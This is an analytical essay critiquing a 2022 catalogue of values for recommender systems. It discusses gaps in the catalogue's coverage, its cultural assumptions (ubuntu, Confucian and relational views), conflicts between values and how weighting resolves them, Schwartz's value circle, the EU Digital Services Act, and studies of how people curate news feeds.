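The catalogue's entry on personal growth could supply part of that idea, since it quotes a wish that people would not always choose the easiest option. But the entry's example design is educational recommenders, and one of its indicators is a survey question about learning new things in life, so a music service could reasonably conclude that the entry does not apply to it. The example design for usefulness is to "show people more of what they rate highly", the approach that Born's group criticizes.

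Telling a service to improve its customers' taste risks snobbery. The group answers that quality means something different in each genre, and that pop and folk music deserve the same attention as opera. That addresses snobbery about genres, but not listeners who want the same 40 songs for the rest of their lives and are entitled to them. A service could respect these listeners by making unfamiliar music optional. To find out whether it helped those who opted in, it could introduce new genres to a random half of them and ask both halves a year later how much they enjoyed listening to music.

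### Entries that stop short of the problem

The catalogue already lists several concerns its critics might raise, including community, tradition, labor and environmental sustainability. But an entry helps only if reading it would lead a team to the problem, and the labor entry doesn't mention the working conditions of the people who make the content.

In their entry on labor, Stray and colleagues interpret the value as meaningful work and mention the harm that unemployment and job insecurity do beyond the loss of income. Their only example design is to show users jobs they would want. The entry leaves out the musicians, video makers and writers whose work fills the feed. If a change in the ranking halves a video maker's audience overnight, she faces the kind of insecurity the entry describes, but the example design would only show her other jobs.

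The entry on fairness covers creators, but mostly in terms of how much attention they get. Suppose two singers each have a million plays a month and the service cuts its payment per play by a fifth. A fairness metric based on exposure wouldn't change, because their shares are still equal, but both singers would earn a fifth less from the service. The main text comes closer to addressing income when it says that a platform must give less popular artists enough exposure to make staying worthwhile. That is a lower standard than a decent living, because it only requires giving artists enough reason to stay.

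Environmental sustainability has more content, but it mixes two problems: what recommendations lead people to buy, such as a repair kit or a new phone, and how much energy the recommender itself uses. The example designs address both, by directing users to climate-friendly options and by reporting the energy use of machine learning models. The only indicator, the carbon footprint of products, covers just the first. A video service that sells no products could score zero even if its data centres used more electricity every year.

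"Tradition, History" has a similar problem. The entry covers rituals, beliefs and customs, but its example design is to promote cultural events. That might raise attendance at a folk festival, but it gives a streaming service no guidance on how to treat folk songs during the rest of the year.

Stray and colleagues have two general replies to complaints like these. They never claimed that the list was complete, and they say that values which seemed marginal in their consultation may still deserve promotion in certain contexts. The first reply is a fair answer about commonality or quality, which a team can add. It is a weaker answer about labor, because labor is already on the list. Somebody may notice that a value is missing, but a team may add job recommendations, tick labor off and believe it has done its duty to creators.

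### Children

The catalogue covers children only briefly, possibly because it is arranged by value and children are a group of people. In its appendix, they appear mainly through "parental controls", one of the example designs for safety. The main text also mentions minors in European law and research on adolescents' well-being.

Machidon (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Ljubljana, gives children much more attention in *Beyond Algorethics*. The paper argues that they are especially vulnerable to features such as autoplay and endless scrolling because the part of the brain that controls impulses is still developing. It cites a 2023 Amnesty International investigation that found TikTok showed a great deal of distressing material to users who had expressed an interest in mental health. It calls for mandatory protections for under-age users and for school lessons about recommenders.

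These arguments are about recommenders in general, but they expose a weakness in the catalogue. Several entries change meaning when the user is a child. Under "Control", users should decide what they see, which few parents would accept for a nine-year-old. Parental controls that let a father read his 16-year-old daughter's searches may make her safer, but they invade her privacy. Young children also can't fill in most of the questionnaires suggested in the appendix. To fix this, the catalogue would need a note for each value on whether the interpretation and the measure still work for a child of six, ten or fifteen.

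### The person and the profile

*Beyond Algorethics* also makes the broadest objection to building values into algorithms. Algorethics is a term from Paolo Benanti, a Vatican adviser on AI, for writing ethical principles into the design of software. Machidon considers this necessary but inadequate. The paper does not discuss the catalogue, but it cites the 2021 review by Stray and others of changes to real recommenders, and objects that such methods depend on "predefined objectives", which may not capture all of human morality. The objection also applies to a catalogue of values, which is a natural source of predefined objectives.

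Machidon argues that a recommender represents a person only as a record of past behaviour, contacts and characteristics such as age. It uses this record to make a prediction, then shows the person things that fit the prediction. Since people are influenced by what they see, they may come to resemble their profiles. A woman who played sad songs for a month after her divorce may get sad songs for the next year, and play them because they are there. Machidon thinks adding values to the formula doesn't remove the problem, because it only describes her with more numbers.

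Reducing a person to a few facts can be harmless. A doctor's notes do this, and most patients are glad that the doctor has them. The harm comes when the record determines what somebody is offered and she can't easily correct it. That is a good argument for letting people inspect and reset their profiles, which would fit under the catalogue's entry on control.

Machidon's own proposals also rely on measurement. Machidon calls for regulation, research, education and standard ways to evaluate whether a recommender increases or restricts people's autonomy. Such evaluations would require someone to define and score autonomy, so the argument is strongest as a warning against expecting metrics to settle moral questions. Stray and colleagues, who treat most metrics as proxies, would mostly agree with that warning.

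Machidon's paper identifies a gap in the catalogue by drawing on Shannon Vallor's idea of moral deskilling, the worry that people who let machines choose for them will get worse at choosing, as craftsmen lost skills to automation. Vallor's list of virtues was one of the catalogue's sources, but no entry is about keeping the ability to judge for oneself. An app that always found the right film, article and charity could do well on usefulness, accuracy and even personal growth while its users got worse at finding things themselves. Machidon offers no evidence that this is happening, but researchers could check, for example by comparing how well long-term users and newcomers find a good article on an unfamiliar subject without recommendations.

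### Values outside the ranking

Born's group does not think its own metric is enough. Ferraro and colleagues write that adding social values to formal models can be useful but is not a full remedy, and that a recommender is much more than its algorithm. It also includes the collection of works it can draw on, their labels, the interface, the editors and the surrounding company. Each of these can favour some values over others, whatever the ranking formula contains.

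A music service's collection matters most, because an algorithm can't recommend songs the service doesn't have. Services license most of their songs from a few large record companies, and some songs cost more than others, so services have a commercial reason to recommend the cheaper ones. A small label in Accra may never get its records onto a service, in which case fair ranking would not help its musicians.

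Commonality has the same limitation, because it measures the share of available works that people see. Suppose a service has ten North African albums and every listener hears the same four, so everyone's familiarity is 0.4. If the service drops the six albums that nobody hears, everyone's familiarity rises to 1 and commonality is perfect. Editors could prevent this by setting the list of albums in advance and including ones the service doesn't yet have.

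Market concentration makes the problem harder to solve within the commercial market. Spotify, Apple, Google and Amazon dominate music streaming in much of the world, and Tencent does in China. If they all license the same music on similar terms, a listener who dislikes the selection has few other options. Born's group argues for public collections as an alternative. The BBC tried something similar in the 2000s with its Creative Archive, which aimed to make publicly funded recordings free for non-commercial use. By 2005 the British Film Institute, Channel 4 and the Open University had joined, but the project faced disputes over rights and resistance from regulators.

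The catalogue covers more than the algorithm. By a rough count, half of the rows in its appendix list only design suggestions outside the ranking, such as captions, limits on screen time and appeals against the removal of posts. The journal version also discusses user controls, audits and regulation at length. But it is written for the operators of existing recommenders, so it takes the pool of items and the structure of the market as given.

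A list could cover these matters. An entry on the variety of suppliers would be at least as concrete as the one on progress. But the engineers who adjust a ranking could not act on it, because they do not negotiate with record companies and cannot break up a market. The entry would be for the executives who sign the licences and for competition authorities.

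## Whose cultures the catalogue reflects

A list of values can be culturally narrow in several ways. It may leave out things that people in other cultures care about, define values as only one culture understands them, or reflect one culture's view of which values matter most. Each fault needs a different remedy, so it matters which of them the 2022 catalogue has.

There is good reason to suspect that the catalogue leans towards US culture, since almost everyone at its workshop was based in the US. But Stray and colleagues write in the appendix that it includes "perspectives from various traditions and cultures", and some of their sources are international. Five of the catalogue's 31 rows refer to UN or UNESCO declarations or treaties. Some example measures for safety and civic engagement come from the World Values Survey, which researchers run in dozens of countries.

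### Irrelevant to platforms, or to the people asked?

In the preprint, Stray and colleagues name five values with "more of a societal flavor": civic engagement, social progress, meaningful work, environmental sustainability, and tradition and history. None of the five came up in their consultation as particularly relevant to online platforms. They write that the importance of these values "varies considerably from one culture to another".

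Tradition and work may have little to do with online platforms in any country, or they may only have seemed irrelevant to the 40 or so people the team consulted. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same question in other countries. If people in Lagos and Jakarta also thought tradition unimportant for a video app, then tradition probably matters little on such platforms in general. Neither version of the catalogue makes such a comparison. If the importance of a value varies between cultures, people from one country are a poor guide to its relevance for platforms that operate in nearly every country.

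The team's own citations suggest that the consultation missed something. The example design for tradition, promoting cultural events, comes from a 2019 study by Chaopreecha on reviving tradition through social media, which uses the Vegetarian Festival in Phuket, Thailand, as its case. So the team knew of at least one place outside the US where tradition and online platforms were closely connected.

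The claim was weakest for civic engagement. Elsewhere in the preprint, Stray and colleagues cite a large experiment in which social media messages raised voter turnout by around 1 per cent. The journal version drops civic engagement from the sentence, treats it as part of public discourse, and adds duty to the remaining four. It keeps the remark about cultural variation, still without a citation.

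### Where ubuntu and Confucian ideas appear

Only two rows of the appendix name a non-Western tradition. "Care, Compassion, Empathy" notes that its ideas "also appear" in Confucian and Buddhist traditions and in ubuntu, and "Tradition, History" mentions that ritual is one of the five central Confucian virtues. In both rows, the non-Western idea supports a value that the team had already defined from other sources, and no entry takes its name or main definition from any of these traditions.

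Ubuntu loses the most in the process. The Nguni saying behind it, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, is a claim about what a person is. In the catalogue, it supports an entry whose example measure is the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire from autism research with items such as "I find it easy to put myself in somebody else's shoes". Someone could score very well on the questionnaire and still recognise no obligations to anybody.

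The catalogue's source for ubuntu has a more demanding idea of it. In *CSR governance framework of South Africa, pre, during and post-apartheid*, Ndiweni and Sibanda examine whether and how ubuntu values entered the country's system for governing corporate social responsibility. They discuss companies, as well as individuals and communities, acting on ubuntu in their daily operations. Applied to recommenders, this would be closer to accountability than to empathy, because it would concern how a music service treats the musicians whose pay it cuts, or how a navigation company treats the residents of a street it fills with traffic.

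The catalogue also places Confucian ritual oddly, grouping it with heritage. Confucian ritual includes ceremonies, but also everyday conduct, such as how to receive a guest, mourn a parent or disagree with a superior. A designer who understood ritual as courtesy would look for it in the comments under a post, and might file it under "Tolerance, Constructive Discourse".

The entry on duty doesn't mention Confucian thought, in which duties to parents are central. Stray and colleagues define duty in contrast to self-interest. But in Confucian ethics, a daughter who looks after her elderly father is also becoming a better person, so what she owes him is hard to separate from what is good for her.

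### Autonomy and privacy if people are made by their relationships

Philosophers who think of people in this relational way disagree about how far to take it. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that, in African thought, the community defines the person. On this view, people become persons by meeting their obligations, and they can fail to become persons. Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, replied that this leaves too little room for individuals, who can question their community's values and reject some of them. Joseph Chan, a political theorist from Hong Kong, finds in Confucian ethics a kind of autonomy in which people should reflect on moral demands and accept them willingly, but need not be free to choose any way of life.

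These differences affect how to measure autonomy. The catalogue lists the Autonomy Scale as an example measure, and one of its components is called "family loyalty autonomy". The name suggests that people score higher the less family loyalty constrains them. If so, a 25-year-old in Accra who turns down a job abroad to care for her mother would lose points, even if she thought about it for months and would make the same choice again. Yet she could be fully autonomous by Chan's standard. It would be fairer to ask whether she stands behind her decision.

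A relational view also changes the explanation of why manipulation is wrong. The objection to the fitness app in the earlier example was that it had planted the wish to run a marathon. If all of a person's goals come partly from other people, an outside origin can't be the problem. The runner's sister might have planted the same wish, but she would care if the runner got injured and would have to face her afterwards, whereas the company mainly gains a subscription. The criticism of the app still holds, but it now depends on what the company owes the runner and who benefits from her new goal.

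A relational approach to privacy would mainly change whose consent counts. Under the catalogue's entry, which quotes a Council of Europe guide, each user decides what happens to their own data. But some data concern several people. If a platform correctly infers from a woman's searches that she carries the gene for Huntington's disease, it has learned that each of her siblings and children has about a one-in-two chance of carrying it. Her consent does not cover these relatives, but a relational approach would give them some say.

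A family with a say over a woman's data might also demand to read her searches. Gyekye's objection to Menkiti applies here, because the woman needs some protection from her community as well as from the company.

The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom defends privacy for what it does, such as protecting citizens from people with power over them. This defence is compatible with Buddhist thought, which denies that there is a permanent self to own any information. Stray and colleagues similarly think privacy gets much of its importance from the other values it serves. So a different idea of the person doesn't necessarily make privacy matter less.

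### What people in other countries say

The broadest survey on these questions comes from New_ Public, an American project that drew up 14 "signals" of a flourishing online public space, including "Cultivate belonging", "Invite everyone to participate" and "Boost community resilience". New_ Public's *A New Year, A New Way of Meeting* reports that its researchers reviewed literature and talked to hundreds of experts from around the world, then used focus groups and a survey to validate the results. In December 2019, the survey covered 20,000 people in 20 countries, according to New_ Public's *New Report! Digital Platform Experiences During the Pandemic* (2021). People rated how important each signal was for the platforms they used, and how well those platforms performed.

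Talia Stroud, who led the research, said in the interview *New_ Public Co-director Talia Stroud on Researching Platforms* that "the fundamentals aren't that different" between countries. But the signals people ranked highest varied by country and platform.

This suggests that people in different countries share many values but prioritise them differently. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because people were rating qualities that experts had chosen. Few people anywhere will say that keeping their information secure is unimportant, and a rating scale gives them no way to add something the experts forgot. The focus groups, in Brazil, Germany, Malaysia, South Africa and the US, gave people a better chance to do so.

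Priorities can also change quickly without culture changing. In July 2020, the researchers resurveyed 3,368 of the same people in those five countries. Among heavy users of the main platforms, more now wanted the platforms to help communities recover after a crisis, and slightly fewer thought it important that platforms keep people's information secure. Stroud suggests that people may have a fairly fixed number of priorities, so that when one rises another falls. A difference between two countries in a single survey could therefore be due to a recent flood or election.

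One signal, giving citizens the chance to help address society's problems, is close to civic engagement, one of the preprint's five "societal" values. New_ Public reports that academics and people in 20 countries agreed that every signal was important, so the preprint's doubts about civic engagement probably came more from the people and literature consulted than from platforms. None of the 14 signals is about tradition, work or the environment, so it is unclear whether the same is true of those values.

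The Reuters Institute's *What do people want?* reports an October 2024 survey of about 2,000 people in each of eight countries: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US. The questions covered problems with platforms and who should solve them. On average across the countries, 87 per cent of respondents were concerned about misinformation and 80 per cent about how big technology companies use personal data. These concerns correspond to accuracy and privacy in the catalogue.

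The countries differed more on responsibility. In South Korea, 77 per cent thought social media platforms should take responsibility for users' false or misleading posts, compared with 73 per cent in Japan and 65 per cent in the US. The 12-point gap between South Korea and the US is too big to ignore, though a majority in every country held this view. The gap may also have causes other than culture. South Koreans rely heavily on domestic services such as KakaoTalk and Naver, so they may have had different companies in mind when they answered.

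The Reuters Institute's survey built on a 2022 report about the US, so its choice of problems was partly American. All eight countries surveyed are democracies, and none is in Africa, South Asia or the Middle East.

### Two studies from China

In *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), Chen, Piao and colleagues studied a large Chinese app for ordering meals and booking local services. In April and May 2021, the researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, conducted interviews in Mandarin with 20 users and ten people who work on the app's recommender. They don't say where the participants lived, but the users very likely lived in China, because the researchers recruited them through WeChat and through flyers at places that handle many of the app's orders.

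The team started with values from published research, discussed them in two focus groups, and revised the list during the interviews. The final list had five values: recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. The team dropped autonomy and controllability because the interviewees gave them little attention.

The food app may explain why autonomy seemed to matter less to Chinese users, since someone choosing lunch has little reason to think about autonomy in any country. To separate the effect of culture from that of the app, researchers would have to interview Americans about a food app or Chinese users about a news app.

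The interviews are more informative about what people mean by a value. On fairness, users mostly worried about inappropriate promotion and price discrimination, in which an app charges some customers more than others for the same thing. The people who build the recommender thought about equal treatment of users and fair exposure for merchants, which are also the main concerns of Stray and colleagues. American shoppers would probably object to price discrimination too, so the difference is more between customers and engineers than between China and the US.

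The other Chinese source, which Kolluri and colleagues used for Alexandria, is Ge and Gretzel's study of the microblogging platform Weibo. The study is a taxonomy of "value co-creation", a term from marketing research, where value usually means what a company and its customers gain from dealing with each other. It is not a catalogue of what Chinese users care about. Alexandria's appendix is also an unreliable guide to the study, because "Duty", "Labor" and the other values it shares by name with the 2022 catalogue are probably mislabelled. It would be unwise to cite these as Chinese values.

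### What each list has that the others lack

The table leaves out the Weibo study because of these doubts.

| List or survey | Who contributed | Examples found only here |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 catalogue | About 40 experts, almost all in the US, and four earlier lists | Awe, duty, labor, tradition, environmental sustainability |
| New_ Public | Hundreds of experts; 20,000 people in 20 countries | Helping communities recover after a crisis |
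| Reuters Institute | About 16,000 people in eight countries | Concern about fake content made with generative AI |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 people interviewed in Mandarin, plus focus groups | Concern about price discrimination |

All four lists include privacy or the handling of personal data. The catalogue is the broadest and the only one to include tradition and duty, which one might expect an American list to lack. This is partly because the team set a low bar for inclusion. The research from other countries therefore gives little support to the criticism that the catalogue leaves out what people elsewhere value.

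But all four started from experts or published research, so they could easily share blind spots. The World Values Survey provides a simple check. It asks people how important family, friends, leisure time, politics, work and religion are in their lives, which is almost exactly how Stray and colleagues define a value.

The catalogue has close matches for friends ("Connection"), leisure ("Entertainment"), politics ("Civic Engagement") and work ("Labor"), but no entry for family or religion. Family appears under privacy, in a phrase about "private and family life", and religion appears under tradition, in a sentence about rites and beliefs. Neither is a separate value in the other three sources.

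These omissions are large because people in almost every country value family most, and religion is very important to most people in much of Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. A team working through the catalogue might not think to let a Muslim household hide cooking videos during fasting hours in Ramadan.

The participants' professions are a likelier explanation for these gaps than the workshop's location, since plenty of Americans are devout and nearly all of them value their families. Statements of AI principles and research on recommenders rarely discuss faith or family life, whichever country they come from. Inviting AI policy experts from Nairobi and Seoul would have made the workshop more international, but it might not have filled either gap.

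### Are the BBC's values universal?

Of the catalogue's sources, the BBC's *Human values* (Kerlin, 2020) makes the strongest claim of universality. It says that human values are inherent to people "across gender, ethnicity and culture", while their relative importance changes with people's circumstances and stage of life.

The research behind this claim did not compare cultures, judging by the BBC's account of its phases. Many of the examples in Kerlin's booklet are British, such as the television show *Love Island* and a skills programme run by Barclays. In *Digital Wellbeing* (2019), Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, called the research "pretty good" but expected that results might vary between countries. This was a guess, but nothing in the BBC's study contradicts it.

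Kerlin's claim rests mainly on the psychological theories the team started from, some of which researchers have tested in many countries. Stroud's results also support a modest version of the claim, that people everywhere recognise much the same values but rank them differently.

The definitions are a bigger problem than the names. The booklet explains recognition by saying that other people "provide external validation to boost our self esteem", and belonging as a need to feel included. Both definitions describe what individuals get from other people, and none of the 14 values is about what individuals owe them. A woman in Soweto might recognise every name on the list and still think that it left out the obligations in any relationship.

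The booklet also defines autonomy as a need for "independence and agency", which combines two things that cross-cultural research separates. In a study published in 2003, the psychologists Valery Chirkov, Richard Ryan and two colleagues asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the US why they followed various cultural practices, some individualist and some collectivist. In all four countries, people who followed the practices willingly tended to have higher well-being than those who felt pressured. This is decent evidence that acting willingly matters in very different cultures, but it doesn't show that independence does. Ryan helped to develop one of the theories that the BBC team used, so the team could have drawn this distinction without new research.

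### How much of the charge holds

The catalogue lacks entries for family and religion, and perhaps for a community's ability to recover from a crisis, but these omissions are the smaller part of the problem. The missing entries would be easy to add, and they would be as useful in Ohio as in Senegal.

The criticism about priorities is harder to judge, because Stray and colleagues deliberately don't rank the values. They come close when they borrow from medical ethics the common view that autonomy, doing good and justice are primary. Someone who started from ubuntu might instead value autonomy because it helps people to be good members of a community. To respect such differences, a platform could survey its users in each country and adjust the weights in its ranking formula. It would have to repeat the surveys, since priorities can shift within months.

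Most of the criticism concerns meaning, which is the hardest part to correct. The catalogue includes autonomy, privacy, duty and ritual, but their definitions and example measures assume an individual who exists first and forms relationships afterwards. A survey can't correct this if it uses the same definitions. Even a simple question can mean different things in different countries. The catalogue's only example measure for safety is the belief that "most people can be trusted". Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel examined this question in 51 countries in 2011 and found that people in Confucian societies took "most people" to mean a much narrower circle. Two countries with the same score may therefore differ considerably in how much people trust strangers.

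Translating the catalogue would leave these assumptions in place. It would be better to ask people from each tradition to define an entry themselves, and to choose a measure only after comparing their definitions. For privacy, a group in Durban might decide that siblings should have a say over genetic data, while a group in Berlin might leave the decision to the individual. A platform operating in both cities would then need two consent forms and a rule for siblings who live in different countries.

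## Conflicts between values and other ways to structure the list

The 32 values in the 2022 catalogue conflict, and the catalogue does not rank them, so a company could accept them all and still not know which post to show first. Stray and colleagues give several examples. Free expression conflicts with safety, because other people may feel threatened if users can say anything they like. A platform that infers from someone's behaviour that they may have a disease could help them get treatment early, but it would intrude on their privacy. People may enjoy an entertaining feed in the short term but benefit more over a year from an informative one.

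### A request for dieting videos

The catalogue's hardest case is a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. Suppose the platform can infer the disorder from her behaviour, and research shows that these videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. Stray and colleagues ask whether it is "reasonable or even obligatory" to thwart her request, and leave the question open.

The entries on control and autonomy are reasons to show her the videos, while those on mental and physical health are reasons to withhold them. Privacy is also a concern, because the platform can protect her health only by inferring something about it that she may not have told anyone. For some people the inference will be wrong. A man losing weight on his doctor's advice would find that his requests to the app had no effect, and he would not know why.

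The platform has several options besides showing or withholding all dieting videos. It could show them when she searches for them but stop recommending them, ask her whether she wants a break from the subject, or let people block a topic while they are well and make the block slow to lift. The block arguably best respects both autonomy and health, because she sets the limit herself, but it does nothing for people who never set one. The catalogue helps a team see which values are at stake, but the team also needs an order of priority to choose among the options.

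### How weights change the order

The same problem arises with ordinary posts. Suppose a news app has one free slot and two items about a bombing, raw footage and a written article. The app scores each item from 0 to 1 on informativeness and on safety, then takes a weighted average of its two scores. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Informativeness | Safety | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
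|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | **0.75** |
| Article | 0.6 | 0.8 | **0.70** | 0.66 |

The article ranks higher with equal weights, but the footage ranks higher if informativeness has a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The order changes when the weight of informativeness passes 4/7, or about 0.57. A company could truthfully report that its app takes both values into account whether the weight is above or below that threshold.

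Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the team scores each value. Suppose the team adopts a more lenient safety scale, which raises the footage's safety score from 0.4 to 0.6 and the article's from 0.8 to 0.9. The footage is no safer than before, and the article still scores higher on safety, but both items now score 0.75 overall.

Some choices don't require weights. If the app also had an unverified clip that scored 0.5 on informativeness and 0.3 on safety, it could reject the clip because the footage and the article each score higher on both values. Engineers call an option Pareto efficient if no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. The clip isn't Pareto efficient, but the footage and the article both are, so this criterion can't settle the choice between them.

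A weighted average also assumes that enough of one value can make up for a lack of another. The team could instead set a minimum safety score of 0.5, which would exclude the footage whatever the weights. Minimums suit rights better than averages do. Stray and colleagues note that a system may need to protect some rights no matter how many other people would prefer otherwise.

Software can help find weights, but only after someone has decided what counts as success. Stray and colleagues describe a 2020 study of Twitter by Smitha Milli and others, who treated a tap on "see less often" as a reliable sign that a user did not value a tweet. They used this to infer the value of likes, shares and other common actions. Other tools run experiments automatically until they find the weights that maximize a chosen measure. Someone must still decide, for example, whether a product has improved if people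 view more items but spend less time on it and report lower satisfaction.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The flat list also doesn't show which values are likely to conflict. Schwartz's theory of basic values does, because it arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, so people can easily pursue them together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

The theory's four broad groups form two opposing pairs. Self-transcendence, which includes caring, tolerance and equality, is opposite self-enhancement, which includes achievement, power and wealth. Openness to change, which includes independent thought and novelty, is opposite conservation, which includes security, tradition and obedience to rules. For example, a manager who works every weekend to win a promotion has less time for her sick father, so achievement conflicts with caring. Tradition and obedience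 to rules are in the same group, and someone who keeps up family traditions will usually find it easy to follow rules too.

The theory fits the catalogue's main conflicts fairly well. Free expression is closest to independent thought, and safety is closest to personal security. Independent thought and personal security are in opposing groups in the theory. The request for dieting videos involves a similar conflict between independent action and security, if security includes health.

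Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used the theory to re-rank feeds on X with a weighted sum like Alexandria's. GPT-4o rated each post from 0 to 6 on each of the refined theory's 19 values, and each user gave every value a weight between −1 and 1.

The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the re-ranked feeds. In the first experiment, 141 Americans compared two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were right about 90 per cent of the time for values such as caring and the protection of nature, but did no better than chance for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others.

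In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed a single weight recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who changed more than one. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 weights, the new feed order had almost no relation to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06.

These results show that people can set priorities among values and see the effect. Each participant used the system in a single session, so the study didn't test whether people would prefer the new feed after a month. The low correlation is weaker evidence against X's ranking than it seems, because the system used X's order only to break ties. A low correlation was therefore likely whatever values people chose.

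The ranking formula makes no use of the circle. A user can give both caring and power a weight of 1, and the system adds them up. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that independent sliders hid some of the conflicts. They checked whether people's weights followed the circle, and report a correlation of −0.15 between how far apart two values are and the product of their weights. They take this to mean that people tended to favour neighbouring values together, but a correlation of that size would explain only about 2 per cent of the variation. The formula printed in the paper also gives neighbouring values the highest "distance". If that formula was used, a negative correlation would mean the opposite. The printed formula may be a mistake, but the evidence that users think in terms of the circle is weak either way.

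The theory describes what motivates people, so it leaves out much of what a company owes them. None of its values covers the accuracy of news, the privacy of personal data or an explanation of how the ranking works. The theory also doesn't assign weights to the values, so a designer who knows that achievement conflicts with caring still has to decide how much of each to show.

### Kinds of harm and who bears them

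In *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* (2020), the philosophers Silvia Milano, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi review the research and group what can go wrong into six areas of concern: inappropriate content, privacy, autonomy and personal identity, opacity, fairness, and wider social effects. They classify problems by whether a system makes someone worse off or violates their rights, and by whether it does so now or creates a risk for later. The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

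| | Harm now | Risk of later harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone is worse off** | A job seeker wastes an hour on unsuitable vacancies | A video app tries out an untested ranking that may keep people up at night |
| **Someone's rights are violated** | A job site hides well-paid posts from women | A platform keeps health data that it may later leak |

Harm can affect any stakeholder, such as a user, a creator, the company or society at large. Milano and her co-authors found that research had concentrated on the people who receive recommendations and neglected everyone else. A team that asks who bears each harm is more likely to notice a musician who loses their audience, or the residents of a street that a navigation app fills with traffic.

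The distinction between rights and other interests also affects whether to use weights or minimums. A job recommender may reasonably show most users slightly less relevant vacancies in order to show a few users much better ones. But most people would not accept hiding jobs from women to improve recommendations for men, however large the improvement.

The classification separates three problems in the case of the dieting videos. Showing the videos creates a risk to the user's health, withholding them may violate her autonomy now, and inferring her disorder may violate her privacy. This describes the case more clearly than a list of values does, but it doesn't determine which problem is worst. The classification also covers only ethical problems, so it includes awe, personal growth and entertainment only as things a person might lose.

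### A list with legal force

Companies can ignore a researcher's list, but large platforms in the EU cannot ignore Article 34 of the Digital Services Act. Stray and colleagues' summary of the Act has three kinds of risk, with wording from the European Commission's 2020 proposal. The final law, which the EU adopted in 2022, requires very large platforms to assess four:

- the spread of illegal content
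- negative effects on fundamental rights, including human dignity, privacy, free expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being

The change in wording matters for recommenders because platforms now also have to consider harm from their own design. The proposal had listed civic discourse and public health under intentional manipulation of a service, for example by networks of fake accounts. Article 34 of the final law names recommender systems among the things platforms must examine. They must assess the risks every year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission can fine a company up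 to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Enforcement was slow to reach recommenders. The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The fine did not concern X's risk assessment. In January 2026, the Commission widened an investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender, including the switch to one based on X's AI model, Grok. In February 2026, it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed how endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalized recommender could harm users' well-being. TikTok could still contest this view or offer changes before a final decision.

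Article 34 gives companies a reason to act, but it doesn't weight the items on its list either. The list includes both free expression and public security, so a platform that demotes violent footage may reduce one risk and increase another. Article 35, on reducing the risks, partly resolves this conflict by requiring platforms to pay particular attention to how their remedies affect fundamental rights. The Act also leaves the first assessment to the company. Because Article 34 concerns only risks, a feed could comply without teaching or inspiring anyone.

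### How young adults weigh values in a news feed

People who assemble a feed have to settle such conflicts one post at a time. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) describes how 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 did this in late 2024. The researchers first showed each person eight Facebook posts for a minute and recorded which ones they engaged with. They then asked each person to divide ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. Everyone in the final sample had engaged with a kind of low-quality news to which they gave at most one coin, because the researchers screened out people without this gap. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is.

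In an interview, participants chose one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They described the values that should guide what this person sees, then built the feed from 15 real posts. Six values came up repeatedly. The discussions centred on balance between viewpoints and on trustworthiness, which 11 people mentioned. Nine mentioned educational content, seven relevance and five entertainment. Participants also wanted to avoid inflammatory or very negative posts.

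When accuracy conflicted with entertainment, participants mostly chose accuracy. One said that entertainment could be mixed in, but "the facts come first". A harder conflict arose over a post that was accurate but likely to make the political parties more hostile to each other. The participant placing it considered throwing it out, but was reluctant because it was true.

Some of the participants' rules don't fit a weighted sum. One participant welcomed entertainment but ruled out posts that were "throwing insults back and forth". If a platform only gave insults a negative weight, an insult that was funny enough could still reach the top of the feed. Another participant disliked posts that told people they were wrong, but included them when they helped an undecided reader see both sides. Such a post can't have a fixed score because its value depends on the reader and the rest of the feed.

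Kim and colleagues compared the participants' finished feeds with one that ranked the same posts by total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random feeds did, and had more trustworthy sources near the top. This is decent evidence that deliberate choices differ from popularity, but weaker evidence about real feeds, which also take account of each user's behaviour.

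Designing for somebody else may also have made participants more high-minded. For example, someone might prescribe fact-checks to a fictional 18-year-old but not read them in their own feed. Kim and colleagues used fictional users so that participants would speak openly instead of trying to look good, but acknowledge that they might reason differently about their own feeds.

Four participants produced something close to an engagement-driven feed. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a social media company would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable, so they ended up choosing posts that grabbed attention. This suggests that good priorities are of little use without good information about the posts. Three of these four participants were Republicans, but the whole sample included only four Republicans, so the study is a poor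 guide to how conservatives weigh these values.

### Who should set the priorities?

Who sets the priorities matters because different groups rank the values differently. In the HERMES project by KInIT, for example, business people emphasised the organisation's goals and efficiency, while outside stakeholders emphasised well-being and effects on society. KInIT's summary gives no figures, so the size of these differences is unclear, but a company that consults only its own staff will probably get a different feed from one that consults the public.

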